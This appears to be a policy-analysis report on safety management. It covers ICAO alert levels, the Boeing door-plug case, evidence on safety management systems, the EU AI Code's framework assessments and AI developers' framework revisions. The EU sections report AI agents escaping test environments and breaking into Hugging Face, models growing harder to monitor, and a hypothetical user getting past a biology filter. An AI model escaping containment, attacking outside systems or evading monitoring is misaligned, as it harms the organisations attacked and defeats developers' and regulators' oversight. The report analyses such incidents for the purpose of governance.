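Between reviews, an airline needs some way to notice that an indicator has moved by more than its normal variation. ICAO's method sets alert levels from the indicator's own history. The airline takes the values from the preceding period and calculates their average, μ, and their population standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average:

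SD = √(Σ(x − μ)² / N)

Here x is each value and N is the number of values. The alert levels for the new period are μ + 1 SD, μ + 2 SD and μ + 3 SD. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives the example of an indicator with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

Suppose the airline with the painted stop lines makes 50,000 departures a month and counts how often a vehicle strikes a parked aircraft. The table gives strikes per 10,000 departures, so a rate of 4 means 20 strikes in the month.

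| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| This year | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Last year's rates add up to 48, so the average is 4. The squared differences from the average add up to 12, and 12 divided by 12 months is 1, whose square root is also 1. This year's alert levels are therefore 5, 6 and 7.

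The airline still has to decide what counts as an alert. If monthly rates vary at random and follow a normal distribution, about 16% of months will exceed the first level even though nothing has changed. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 87%, and a board that met every time would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. This airline adopts a stricter rule from the 2013 edition of ICAO's manual: one value above the third level, two in a row above the second, or three in a row above the first. Under that rule, February's 6 is not an alert, but July triggers one because May, June and July are all above 5.

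ICAO says a breach is "not necessarily catastrophic or an indication of failure". It brings the matter to people who decide whether to act. In this case, investigators find that 38 of the 90 strikes from May to July involved a larger aircraft type that the airline introduced in May. In 31 of those, the driver had stopped at the line as required. The larger aircraft's engines sit closer to the line, and drivers clip them while turning away.

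Retraining the drivers would do little, because most of them followed the procedure. The control doesn't work for the new aircraft, so the problem goes back to safety risk management. At its August meeting, the board pays for a person to guide vehicles around the new aircraft while staff work out where the stop line should go. Moving it outwards would put waiting vehicles on a service road, so staff have to assess that hazard too. They settle on a new line and a narrower service road, and the airline repaints the affected stands in September. The board also asks why nobody checked the stop lines before the aircraft arrived, and adds stand markings to the list of checks before any change of fleet.

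By November the rate has fallen to 3. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because airlines act after unusually bad months, and the months that follow tend to be more ordinary. A better test would compare the change in strikes on the new type after the repainting with the change on the rest of the fleet.

Another weakness of the method is that last year's winter peak raised the standard deviation, which made the alert levels more lenient in summer, when strikes are usually few. May's rate was already twice that of the previous May, so a comparison with the same month would have prompted the question two months earlier. A bigger worry is that an airline that recalculates its levels every year can gradually come to accept worse performance, unless it also keeps a fixed target or an older baseline. This year's average is 5 and its standard deviation about 1.15, so next year's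 first alert level rises to about 6.15, and another three months at 6 would no longer trigger an alert.

ICAO considers alert levels best suited to purely technical systems, such as engine monitoring, which produce plenty of reliable data, and less meaningful where people's behaviour matters. Annex 19 does not require an alert level for each indicator. The manual advises organisations to reconsider an indicator that always reads zero or 100%, because it is unlikely to help senior managers make decisions. An alert level can still be calculated from such an indicator's standard deviation of zero, but a level based on a year without events gives almost no information about how likely an event is.

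### Managing change and improving the system

The new aircraft type should have prompted a check of the stop lines before it arrived. Element 3.2 of Annex 19, on the management of change, covers such cases, and the text in ICAO's letter on Amendment 2 leaves that element unchanged.

The manual suggests that an organisation define in advance which changes trigger the formal process. Likely triggers include new equipment, a new base, a restructuring, large changes in staffing and the departure of key people. Staff then describe the change, identify who and what it affects, identify hazards, and plan who will do what by when. Someone with authority confirms that the change is safe to make. The last step is an assurance plan, which sets out what to check during or after the change, including the assumptions behind it. For the new aircraft, one assumption would have been that the old stop lines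 left enough room.

ICAO notes that small changes often go unnoticed, although their cumulative effect can be considerable, and recommends that organisations regularly review their system descriptions. An airline might shorten the time its aircraft spend at the stand by two minutes each season, without any single cut reaching the threshold for a formal assessment. After five seasons, drivers would have ten minutes less for the same work. Periodic review is useful here because it takes place even if nobody has reported a change.

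The American rule has no separate section on the management of change. It requires safety risk management for new systems, revisions to existing systems and new operational procedures, and it requires monitoring to detect changes in the operating environment. These requirements are similar in substance but are spread across several sections.

Element 3.3 covers "continual" improvement, which the text before the amendment called "continuous". An organisation must monitor and assess its SMS processes "to maintain or continually improve" the overall effectiveness of the SMS. The words "maintain or" allow an organisation with a good system to keep it as it is. Element 3.3 also concerns safety management processes, while the duty to validate risk controls is in element 3.1. An airline could therefore satisfy 3.3 by answering hazard reports faster, without making the stop line any safer.

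ICAO's manual lists management reviews as one method of continual improvement. Under the manual, senior managers should look for overall trends in all the available safety performance information and review how effective the safety management system is, without relying on indicators alone to judge its effectiveness. The manual also lists safety culture surveys as a method, and the next case shows why a board might want them.

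### Boeing and the missing door-plug bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an additional exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts meant to keep the plug from moving upwards were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

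Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that damaged rivets beside it could be repaired. Boeing had a risk control for this situation. Anyone who removed or disturbed an installed part was supposed to create a removal record, which would prompt others to reinstall the part and inspect the work. Nobody created one for the plug, so no one inspected the work, and the aircraft went into service and flew for about two months.

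An audit of removal records could easily have missed this. An auditor who drew 60 records at random and found every one complete would have learned only that employees fill in the form properly once they have started it. The dangerous cases have no form, so they can't appear in the sample. To find them, the auditor would have to start from the repair work and identify the jobs that must have required removing a part.

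In its 2025 report, the NTSB traced problems with the parts-removal process back about ten years. Boeing had made corrections, but the board judged them ineffective. The written instruction remained hard to use, and employees could not consistently tell from it when they needed a removal record. On-the-job training lacked structure. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened a door plug before, and he was away when the work took place. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the process correctly and consistently.

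This suggests why the corrections did not hold. If each missing record is treated as one worker's failure to follow the procedure, the natural response is a reminder or more training. After ten years of similar findings, it is more reasonable to conclude that the procedure does not work as a risk control and needs to be redesigned. The NTSB also criticised the FAA, whose surveillance and audit planning had not adequately identified the repeated nonconformities or ensured that Boeing dealt with them. A ten-year pattern is hard to see when people open and close findings one at a time. The American rule requires organisations to keep safety assurance records for at least five years, so an organisation that kept only the minimum could lose half of such a history.

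After the accident, Boeing worked on a design change to ensure that a plug closes completely after someone has opened it, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA require the change on aircraft already in service. A physical control like this relies much less on a worker remembering a form.

When the accident happened, a separate expert panel was finishing a study of Boeing's safety management. Congress had required the FAA to convene the panel after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its subject was Boeing's safety culture and use of authority delegated by the FAA. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, ran seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people. Its February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

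The panel found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, so they were "present" on the scale that inspectors use. But many employees did not understand their role in the SMS, and the procedures and training were complex and kept changing. The panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Interviewees doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation, and employees at various levels had trouble telling the company's safety measures apart or knowing what they were for.

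Those findings matter for management review because if employees doubt that it is safe to report problems, fewer problems will appear in the executives' papers, and executives may mistake a month with few reports for a good one. The panel's report describes conditions in which ten years of trouble with one process could continue without a lasting fix from senior management. The panel did not investigate flight 1282, however, so its report cannot show that poor reporting caused the accident.

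Boeing's SMS was then voluntary and fairly new, and the NTSB found that it had not proactively identified and mitigated the risk in the removal process. Defenders of SMS can fairly say that the case shows what happens before a company has its system working, but their argument would be stronger with good evidence that mature systems prevent accidents.

### Whether an SMS reduces accidents

Before the FAA required airlines to have an SMS, its analysts reviewed airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 and identified 123 whose causes an SMS could have mitigated. The first count was 172, which the FAA reduced after public comments. The FAA estimated the rule's cost at $135.1 million in present value over ten years and its benefits at between $104.9 million and $241.9 million. The low estimate of the benefits was less than the cost, which excluded whatever airlines would spend on fixing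 the problems they found.

These figures are forecasts. The analysts read accident reports and judged whether an SMS would have caught the causes at airlines that did not have one, which is much easier once the causes are known. The estimate also depended on airlines acting on what they found. It was a reasonable basis for a regulation that Congress had ordered anyway, but it is not evidence that an SMS worked anywhere.

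Matthew Thomas's *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the country's accident investigator, found 37 directly relevant articles among about 2,000. Only 19 of the 37 used an objective measure of safety performance. Organisations with a certified safety management system generally had lower accident rates, but the studies disagreed on which parts of the system made the difference. Few of the studies were of high quality, and there was little research on industries such as aviation, where accidents are rare and severe.

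Lynda Robson and colleagues (2007) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of workplace safety systems, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*. They found mostly favourable results, but the studies were too few and their methods too weak to recommend for or against such systems. Favourable results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that introduced an SMS and saw no change has little reason to publish that.

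Selection is also a problem, because a company that already takes safety seriously is more likely to seek certification, so its lower accident rate may have come first. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) addressed this by studying American workplaces certified to an occupational safety standard. Safer workplaces were indeed more likely to seek certification, but they also had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after certification than would otherwise have been expected. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, and it makes such systems harder to dismiss as paperwork. However, it concerns cuts, falls and strains, which happen often enough to count. An organisation can become good at preventing those and remain poor at preventing a rare disaster with different causes.

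Christian Uhrenholdt Madsen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems 'Work'*, reviewed research on the same standard and concluded that results depend on how an organisation adapts it and builds it into ordinary work. That is plausible and fits what the expert panel found at Boeing. But it makes it harder to test whether these systems work, because people can blame any failure afterwards on poor implementation. Researchers would need to grade each system's quality before they knew its accident record.

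The FAA's own count suggests that it would be difficult to show from airline accidents whether an SMS prevents them. If the 123 accidents are the number that would occur in ten years without an SMS, and an SMS prevents a fifth of them, the next ten years would have about 98. Because accident counts vary by chance, the difference between the two totals has a standard error of roughly the square root of their sum, or about 15. The expected difference of 25 is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the two that researchers commonly require. Twenty years of national data might well fail to reveal a worthwhile improvement. Airlines would also have bought safer aircraft and better warning systems in that time, making it harder to isolate the effect of an SMS.

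Lesser events are more common and would give a study more data, provided that they precede accidents. Researchers could study the extension of the American rule to charter operators, some of which have run a voluntary SMS for years while others have until May 2027 to introduce one. They could compare how often aircraft in each group make unstable approaches before and after the change. However, few small operators record that data, and the early volunteers were probably among the more careful companies to begin with.

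## What the EU Code requires a framework assessment to examine

Under section 5.73 of the American rule, an airline's executive must consider whether risk controls are effective. The nearest equivalent in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the framework assessment in Measure 1.3. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives this assessment only about a page, and much of what it requires depends on how a developer interprets a few words.

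### What starts an assessment

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been or will be "materially undermined".

Measure 1.3 gives three examples of such grounds. First, a developer might foresee that an upcoming change in how it builds models, such as letting them do most of the work of training their successors, would make the risk from at least one model unacceptable. Second, a serious incident, or a near miss that could have become one, might indicate that a risk is already unacceptable. Third, a model's risk might have changed materially because its safeguards have become less effective or its capabilities have grown.

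The incident can involve another developer's model if it is a "similar model", meaning one that the signatory assumes to have much the same capabilities. If one developer's AI agents broke out of a test environment, its competitors might therefore have to assess their own frameworks. Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft similarly learn from each other's incidents, although AI developers know much less about each other's models than airlines know about a Boeing 737.

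In all these cases the developer decides whether a change is material. Airlines set their alert levels in advance. The Code similarly requires a framework to specify trigger points at which the developer will run lighter tests on a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, places one at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Measure 1.3 does not require an advance trigger for the framework assessment, but a developer could adopt one, such as a set rate of successful attacks on a safeguard.

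### What the assessment must contain

In the adequacy part, the signatory assesses whether the processes and measures in its framework are "appropriate" for the systemic risks from its models. It must consider how it develops, releases and uses the models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. Suppose a framework protects a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) against criminal gangs but not against foreign intelligence services. If the signatory expects to have a model within eight months that such a service would want to steal, the framework is already inadequate, even though no current model needs better protection.

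In the adherence part, the signatory lists any times it has not followed the framework since the last assessment and explains why. It must also identify any measures needed to keep following the framework. For example, suppose the framework requires stronger security before a model reaches a certain level, and that security takes ten months to build. A developer that has not started building it eight months before the model reaches that level is still following the framework but will later breach it. When past lapses or missing measures create a risk of future non-adherence, the signatory must make a remediation plan.

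A developer that regards a lapse as a one-off therefore needs no plan for it, even if the lapse shares a cause with others, as with Boeing's missing removal records. Recording the reasons should help, because anyone who compares several assessments can see whether the same reason recurs. Measure 1.3 sets no deadline for completing a remediation plan and does not require a check that the plan worked, although the next assessment should pick up a repeated lapse.

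If the framework itself is inadequate, the signatory must update it "without undue delay" after the assessment. The framework must also remain at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the practices that developers currently accept as best. Reviewers therefore need to know what other companies do. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures in an earlier draft of the Code. Reviewers can use these documents for comparison, but they mostly show what companies have promised, which is weak evidence of how well their safeguards work.

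Each update needs a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. A developer that has broken its framework could restore adherence by relaxing the framework, much as an airline manager could loosen the definition of a stable approach. The state-of-the-art requirement limits this, and an accurate changelog would at least make the change visible.

### The six-monthly Model Report update

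A framework covers all of a developer's models, while a Model Report usually covers one. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Such grounds could include a near miss, giving the model new tools, or better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the original results. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the signatory must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version.

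The signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Measure 1.2 ties both kinds of update to a full risk assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It may reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

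The six-monthly duty has three exceptions. One applies if the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed since the last report. This is risky because a safeguard can weaken while the model stays the same, for example if attackers share a new way past a filter. The developer would then have to update the report only if it noticed the problem and considered it serious enough.

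Another exception applies if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. The new model needs its own report, so this avoids some duplication. However, most customers may keep using the older model, which could lose its six-monthly schedule altogether once it is no longer among the developer's most capable. The last exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every identified risk. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm.

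### Two models and one near miss

Suppose a developer releases Model A in March 2026 and Model B, from a new and larger training run, in September. In November, a user gets past Model B's biology filter and obtains part of a dangerous procedure before an employee notices and closes the account. The developer concludes that this near miss could mean the model's risk is unacceptable.

| Date | Event | Rule in the Code |
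|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2026 | The developer approves its framework | It must do so at least two weeks before releasing the model |
| 23 February 2026 | The AI Office gets access to the framework | Five business days after approval |
| 2 March 2026 | The developer releases Model A and provides its Model Report | The 12-month clock starts |
| 2 September 2026 | Six months have passed since Model A's report | No update, because Model B will follow within a month |
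| 7 September 2026 | The developer releases Model B and provides its Model Report | Model B may start another 12-month clock |
| 16 November 2026 | The near miss occurs | Possible grounds for a Model Report update and a framework assessment |
| 14 December 2026 | The AI Office gets the updated report on Model B | "Reasonable" time allowed; the next update is due by 14 June 2027 |
| 21 December 2026 | The developer finishes its framework assessment | No deadline |
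| 18 January 2027 | The developer approves a revised framework | "Without undue delay" |
| 25 January 2027 | The AI Office gets access to the revised framework | Five business days after approval |

It is unclear when the next framework assessment is due, because Measure 1.3 refers to "the model" and the developer has more than one. If the 12 months always run from Model A's release, the assessment is due by 2 March 2027, only ten weeks after the last one. If the 12 months restart with the December assessment, it is due by 21 December 2027. If each model has its own 12-month period, the developer must carry out one assessment by March and another by September.

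The most sensible reading is probably that a developer should never go more than 12 months between assessments, but it would help if the AI Office confirmed this. A developer might also argue that the 12 months run only from its latest release, so that a company releasing a new model every ten months would never reach a scheduled assessment. That argument would be hard to defend, because Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

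Whether Model B starts a clock depends on how the developer made it. METR quotes European Commission guidelines that treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, as the same model. If the developer had made Model B by training Model A further, the two would have counted as one model with one clock, even if the later version was far more capable.

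It is also unclear how soon the assessment must follow the near miss. The developer in this example took five weeks, and Measure 1.3 would not clearly have prohibited five months. The Code does set deadlines for serious incidents, which signatories must report within two to fifteen days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, and incident reports to the AI Office include them only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

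### Whether the assessment must ask if safeguards work

Other parts of the Code do require developers to test their safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be sufficiently robust against attempts to defeat them, whether by jailbreaking (writing prompts designed to get past a safeguard) or by training the model further to remove them. Appendix 3.3 requires model evaluations to assess how effective the mitigations are, including whether they work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

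The more a developer relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. For example, a developer needs to do little testing of its biology filter if it shows that its model is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it must test the filter thoroughly if its case for release depends on it. This is reasonable provided the developer has not underestimated what the model can do.

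The EU Code (Samwald et al.) sets separate requirements for security in Appendix 4.5, including simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and integrity tests of staff. It requires regular reviews by independent experts only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The Model Report comes fairly close to measuring effectiveness, because it must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have drawn out as fully as they can.

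Measure 1.3 does not require reviewers to use any of these results. It mentions loss of effectiveness only as an example of a reason to start an assessment. In recital (a), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing the effectiveness of their mitigations, but the recital does not specify where they should do so.

The case for including effectiveness rests on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If tests show that most attackers can defeat a filter, it does not achieve its purpose, and a reviewer could hardly call it appropriate. It would also be odd to require a developer to start an assessment because a safeguard had failed, but let it complete the assessment without considering the failure.

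However, the adequacy part covers the processes and measures "in the Framework", and a framework need only describe them at a high level. A reviewer could read that the company uses a filter, monitors accounts and restricts access to its riskiest models, agree that these are sensible measures, and stop there. An aviation inspector would call that a finding of "suitable". The Code also lists what an adequacy assessment must take into account, and the list does not include test results.

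The broader reading seems better because it fits the Code's definition and aim. But a developer that adopted the narrower reading would not clearly be in breach, and its assessment could be formally complete without including any test results.

The adherence part narrows this gap somewhat. A framework has to describe how the developer tests its models and decides whether their risks are acceptable, so a developer would violate its framework if it skipped a required test or released a model after deciding that the risk was unacceptable. But a developer that ran a weak test on schedule and believed the result would have followed its framework.

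The table compares the framework assessment with section 5.73.

| Section 5.73 of the American rule | Measure 1.3 of the Code |
|---|---|
| Compliance with risk controls | Adherence to the framework, with reasons for any lapse |
| Effectiveness of risk controls | Not named, though arguably part of "appropriate" |
| Changes in the operating environment and new hazards | Grounds for an early assessment, plus a 12-month look ahead |
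| Performance of the SMS itself | Whether the framework's processes are appropriate |
| Performance against safety objectives | No direct equivalent; developers apply risk acceptance criteria to each model |
| Review by the accountable executive | No reviewer named; Measure 8.1 covers responsibilities |
| No fixed interval | Every 12 months or sooner |

Measure 1.3 is stricter than the American rule on timing and on the reasons for lapses, but weaker on effectiveness. A developer should still go back to a full risk assessment when a safeguard stops working, much as an airline goes back to safety risk management when a control is ineffective. But the developer does that work under Measure 7.6, so it can finish the work on one model without asking why its framework allowed the safeguard to fail.

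### What the AI Office receives

Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and its updates within five business days of their confirmation. A framework or update is "confirmed" when the signatory has completed its own approval procedure. Neither Measure 1.3 nor Measure 1.4 requires the signatory to hand over the framework assessment.

If an assessment leads to no change in the framework, the AI Office may receive nothing, not even a remediation plan, and may not know that the assessment took place. For example, a developer might find that its staff released two updates before finishing the required tests, and respond by hiring more testers. The framework already requires the tests, so its wording need not change, and no changelog would mention the lapse.

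Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management so that they can show the AI Office on request that they adhere to the Code. That probably includes framework assessments, though the measure doesn't mention them and lets signatories wait to compile the information until the AI Office requests it. The AI Act provides firmer powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require documents from a developer under Article 91, and if those are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

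Model Reports contain much more evidence than a changelog. Each must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the safety mitigations and their limitations. The AI Office may therefore know much more about whether a filter works than about what the developer concluded about its framework.

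### Whether 12 months is too long

A common measure of AI progress is the task horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that one such measure was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a developer whose models could complete two-hour tasks at one annual assessment would have models that could complete fourteen-hour tasks at the next. Critics of the 12-month interval can reasonably question whether an assessment of the earlier models would still be useful.

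However, a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, and a good framework covers more than one level of capability. For the main systemic risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, a developer must define risk tiers, at least one of which its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If those tiers are well chosen, the framework can remain adequate while the models improve quickly.

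The 12-month look ahead also depends on the accuracy of the developer's forecast. A developer that expected the task horizon to double every seven months would have prepared for tasks of about six and a half hours, less than half the length its models could actually complete.

Defenders of the interval can reply that event triggers and Model Reports cover the months between assessments. This is fairly convincing for tests of safeguards, because a company that releases a more capable model every few months must normally carry out a full risk assessment each time, so it will usually test its safeguards more than once a year.

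Those assessments do not require anyone to re-examine the framework's assumptions. Every model might pass under tiers that had become too lenient, or staff might keep skipping the same step under pressure to release. A series of small changes might also never count as a "material" change. ICAO's advice to review system descriptions regularly addresses the same problem at airlines.

Event triggers also work only if the developer knows about the event. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported her saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. If she is right, event triggers are least reliable for loss of control, one of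 the main risks that frameworks are supposed to address. A fixed date prompts a review even when nobody has noticed a problem.

It would probably be more useful to require an assessment whenever a model is about to reach a new risk tier, with the annual date as a backstop, than to simply shorten the interval. Developers can already write that rule into their own frameworks. Quarterly assessments could easily become paperwork, and three months may be too short to tell whether a correction has worked.

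### AI Office action by December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A signatory that released a model in August 2025 would have reached its first 12-month assessment date in August 2026.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

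By then, AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. In the best-known case, according to ECO, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information always came first and that formal investigations were also possible.

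On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it also asked how the companies had corrected their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that this covered changes to risk assessment, security and safety practices, and that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A company that had assessed its framework well after the incidents should already have most of the answers.

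The companies may object that the Act covers only models already on the market, whereas these agents were still in testing. Some legal experts make this argument, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Both companies also signed the Code, which gives them less room for this argument. Its signatories recognise in recital (a) that risk management covers development before release, and its grounds for an early framework assessment include incidents involving "their models", with no condition that those models be on sale.

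Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. They were concerned that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and evaluation results. The EU should be able to verify framework assessments too, since the developer decides when it has grounds for one, carries it out and keeps the result. The AI Office could start by asking each developer that signed the Code for its most recent assessment.

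## How developers revise their frameworks and check their own compliance

The EU Code does not require developers to publish their framework assessments, so outsiders learn about these reviews mostly from the developers' own policies. Those policies state how often a company will review its framework, who may change it and what the company will make public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its process in the most detail, and it issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. With that record, readers can ask whether a revision makes people safer or only makes the framework easier to follow.

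### California's annual review and the companies' schedules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, review it at least once a year, and update it as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification for the change, within 30 days. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

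SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, and uses outside parties to check whether the safeguards work. But it leaves the methods to the developer and does not list what the annual review must examine. A company could probably meet the review requirement by rereading its framework and deciding that nothing needed to change. Measure 1.3 of the Code is more demanding because it requires at least a list of lapses and a look at the next 12 months.

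The law constrains large developers more once they publish a framework. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This should deter companies from breaking their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague.

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, so the five older entries may be out of date.

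| Developer | Interval and triggers | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for much more capable models; policy changes as needed | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes; the board approves them | Policy, changelog, Roadmap, redacted Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | At least once a year | Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership decides | Framework; test results with major releases |
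| Google DeepMind | At least once a year, or sooner if something has materially undermined adequacy or adherence | Internal governance bodies | Framework; safety results for its models |
| Meta | As the technology and understanding of its risks develop | Senior managers judge each model's risk | Framework |
| Microsoft | A discussion every six months | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption | Framework; updates where appropriate |
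| xAI | Regular reviews of adherence | An owner for each main risk | Framework |

Google DeepMind's wording closely follows Measure 1.3. Microsoft's six-monthly discussion is twice as frequent as California's minimum, but people can hold a discussion without checking any records. Anthropic has a fixed schedule for reporting on risk but none for revising its policy. That policy is voluntary, and Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic can therefore change the better-known policy without changing the document that California can enforce.

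### Five versions between February and July 2026

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first two versions, from 2023 and 2024, relied on commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a given capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of this on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer listed required safeguards for future models and instead described the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that even an employee with full access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. It also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

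Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the threshold for automated research, meaning AI that greatly speeds up the development of AI. Version 3.0 had set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of past progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that this could refer to either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and that it had meant the overall rate. A company might double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled the rate of progress, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

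Version 3.2, of 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, making one part harder for a model to meet and another easier. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Version 3.3 covers models that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists such a project would otherwise need, which is a harder test. But version 3.0 concerned weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, while version 3.3 includes weapons about as damaging. Readers could not tell from Anthropic's summary, which said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", that the threshold had changed in both ways.

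The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It narrows the automated research threshold again. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend might well stay steady. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, and guarantees that at least 200 employees will receive the complete report, which previously went to all regular-clearance staff.

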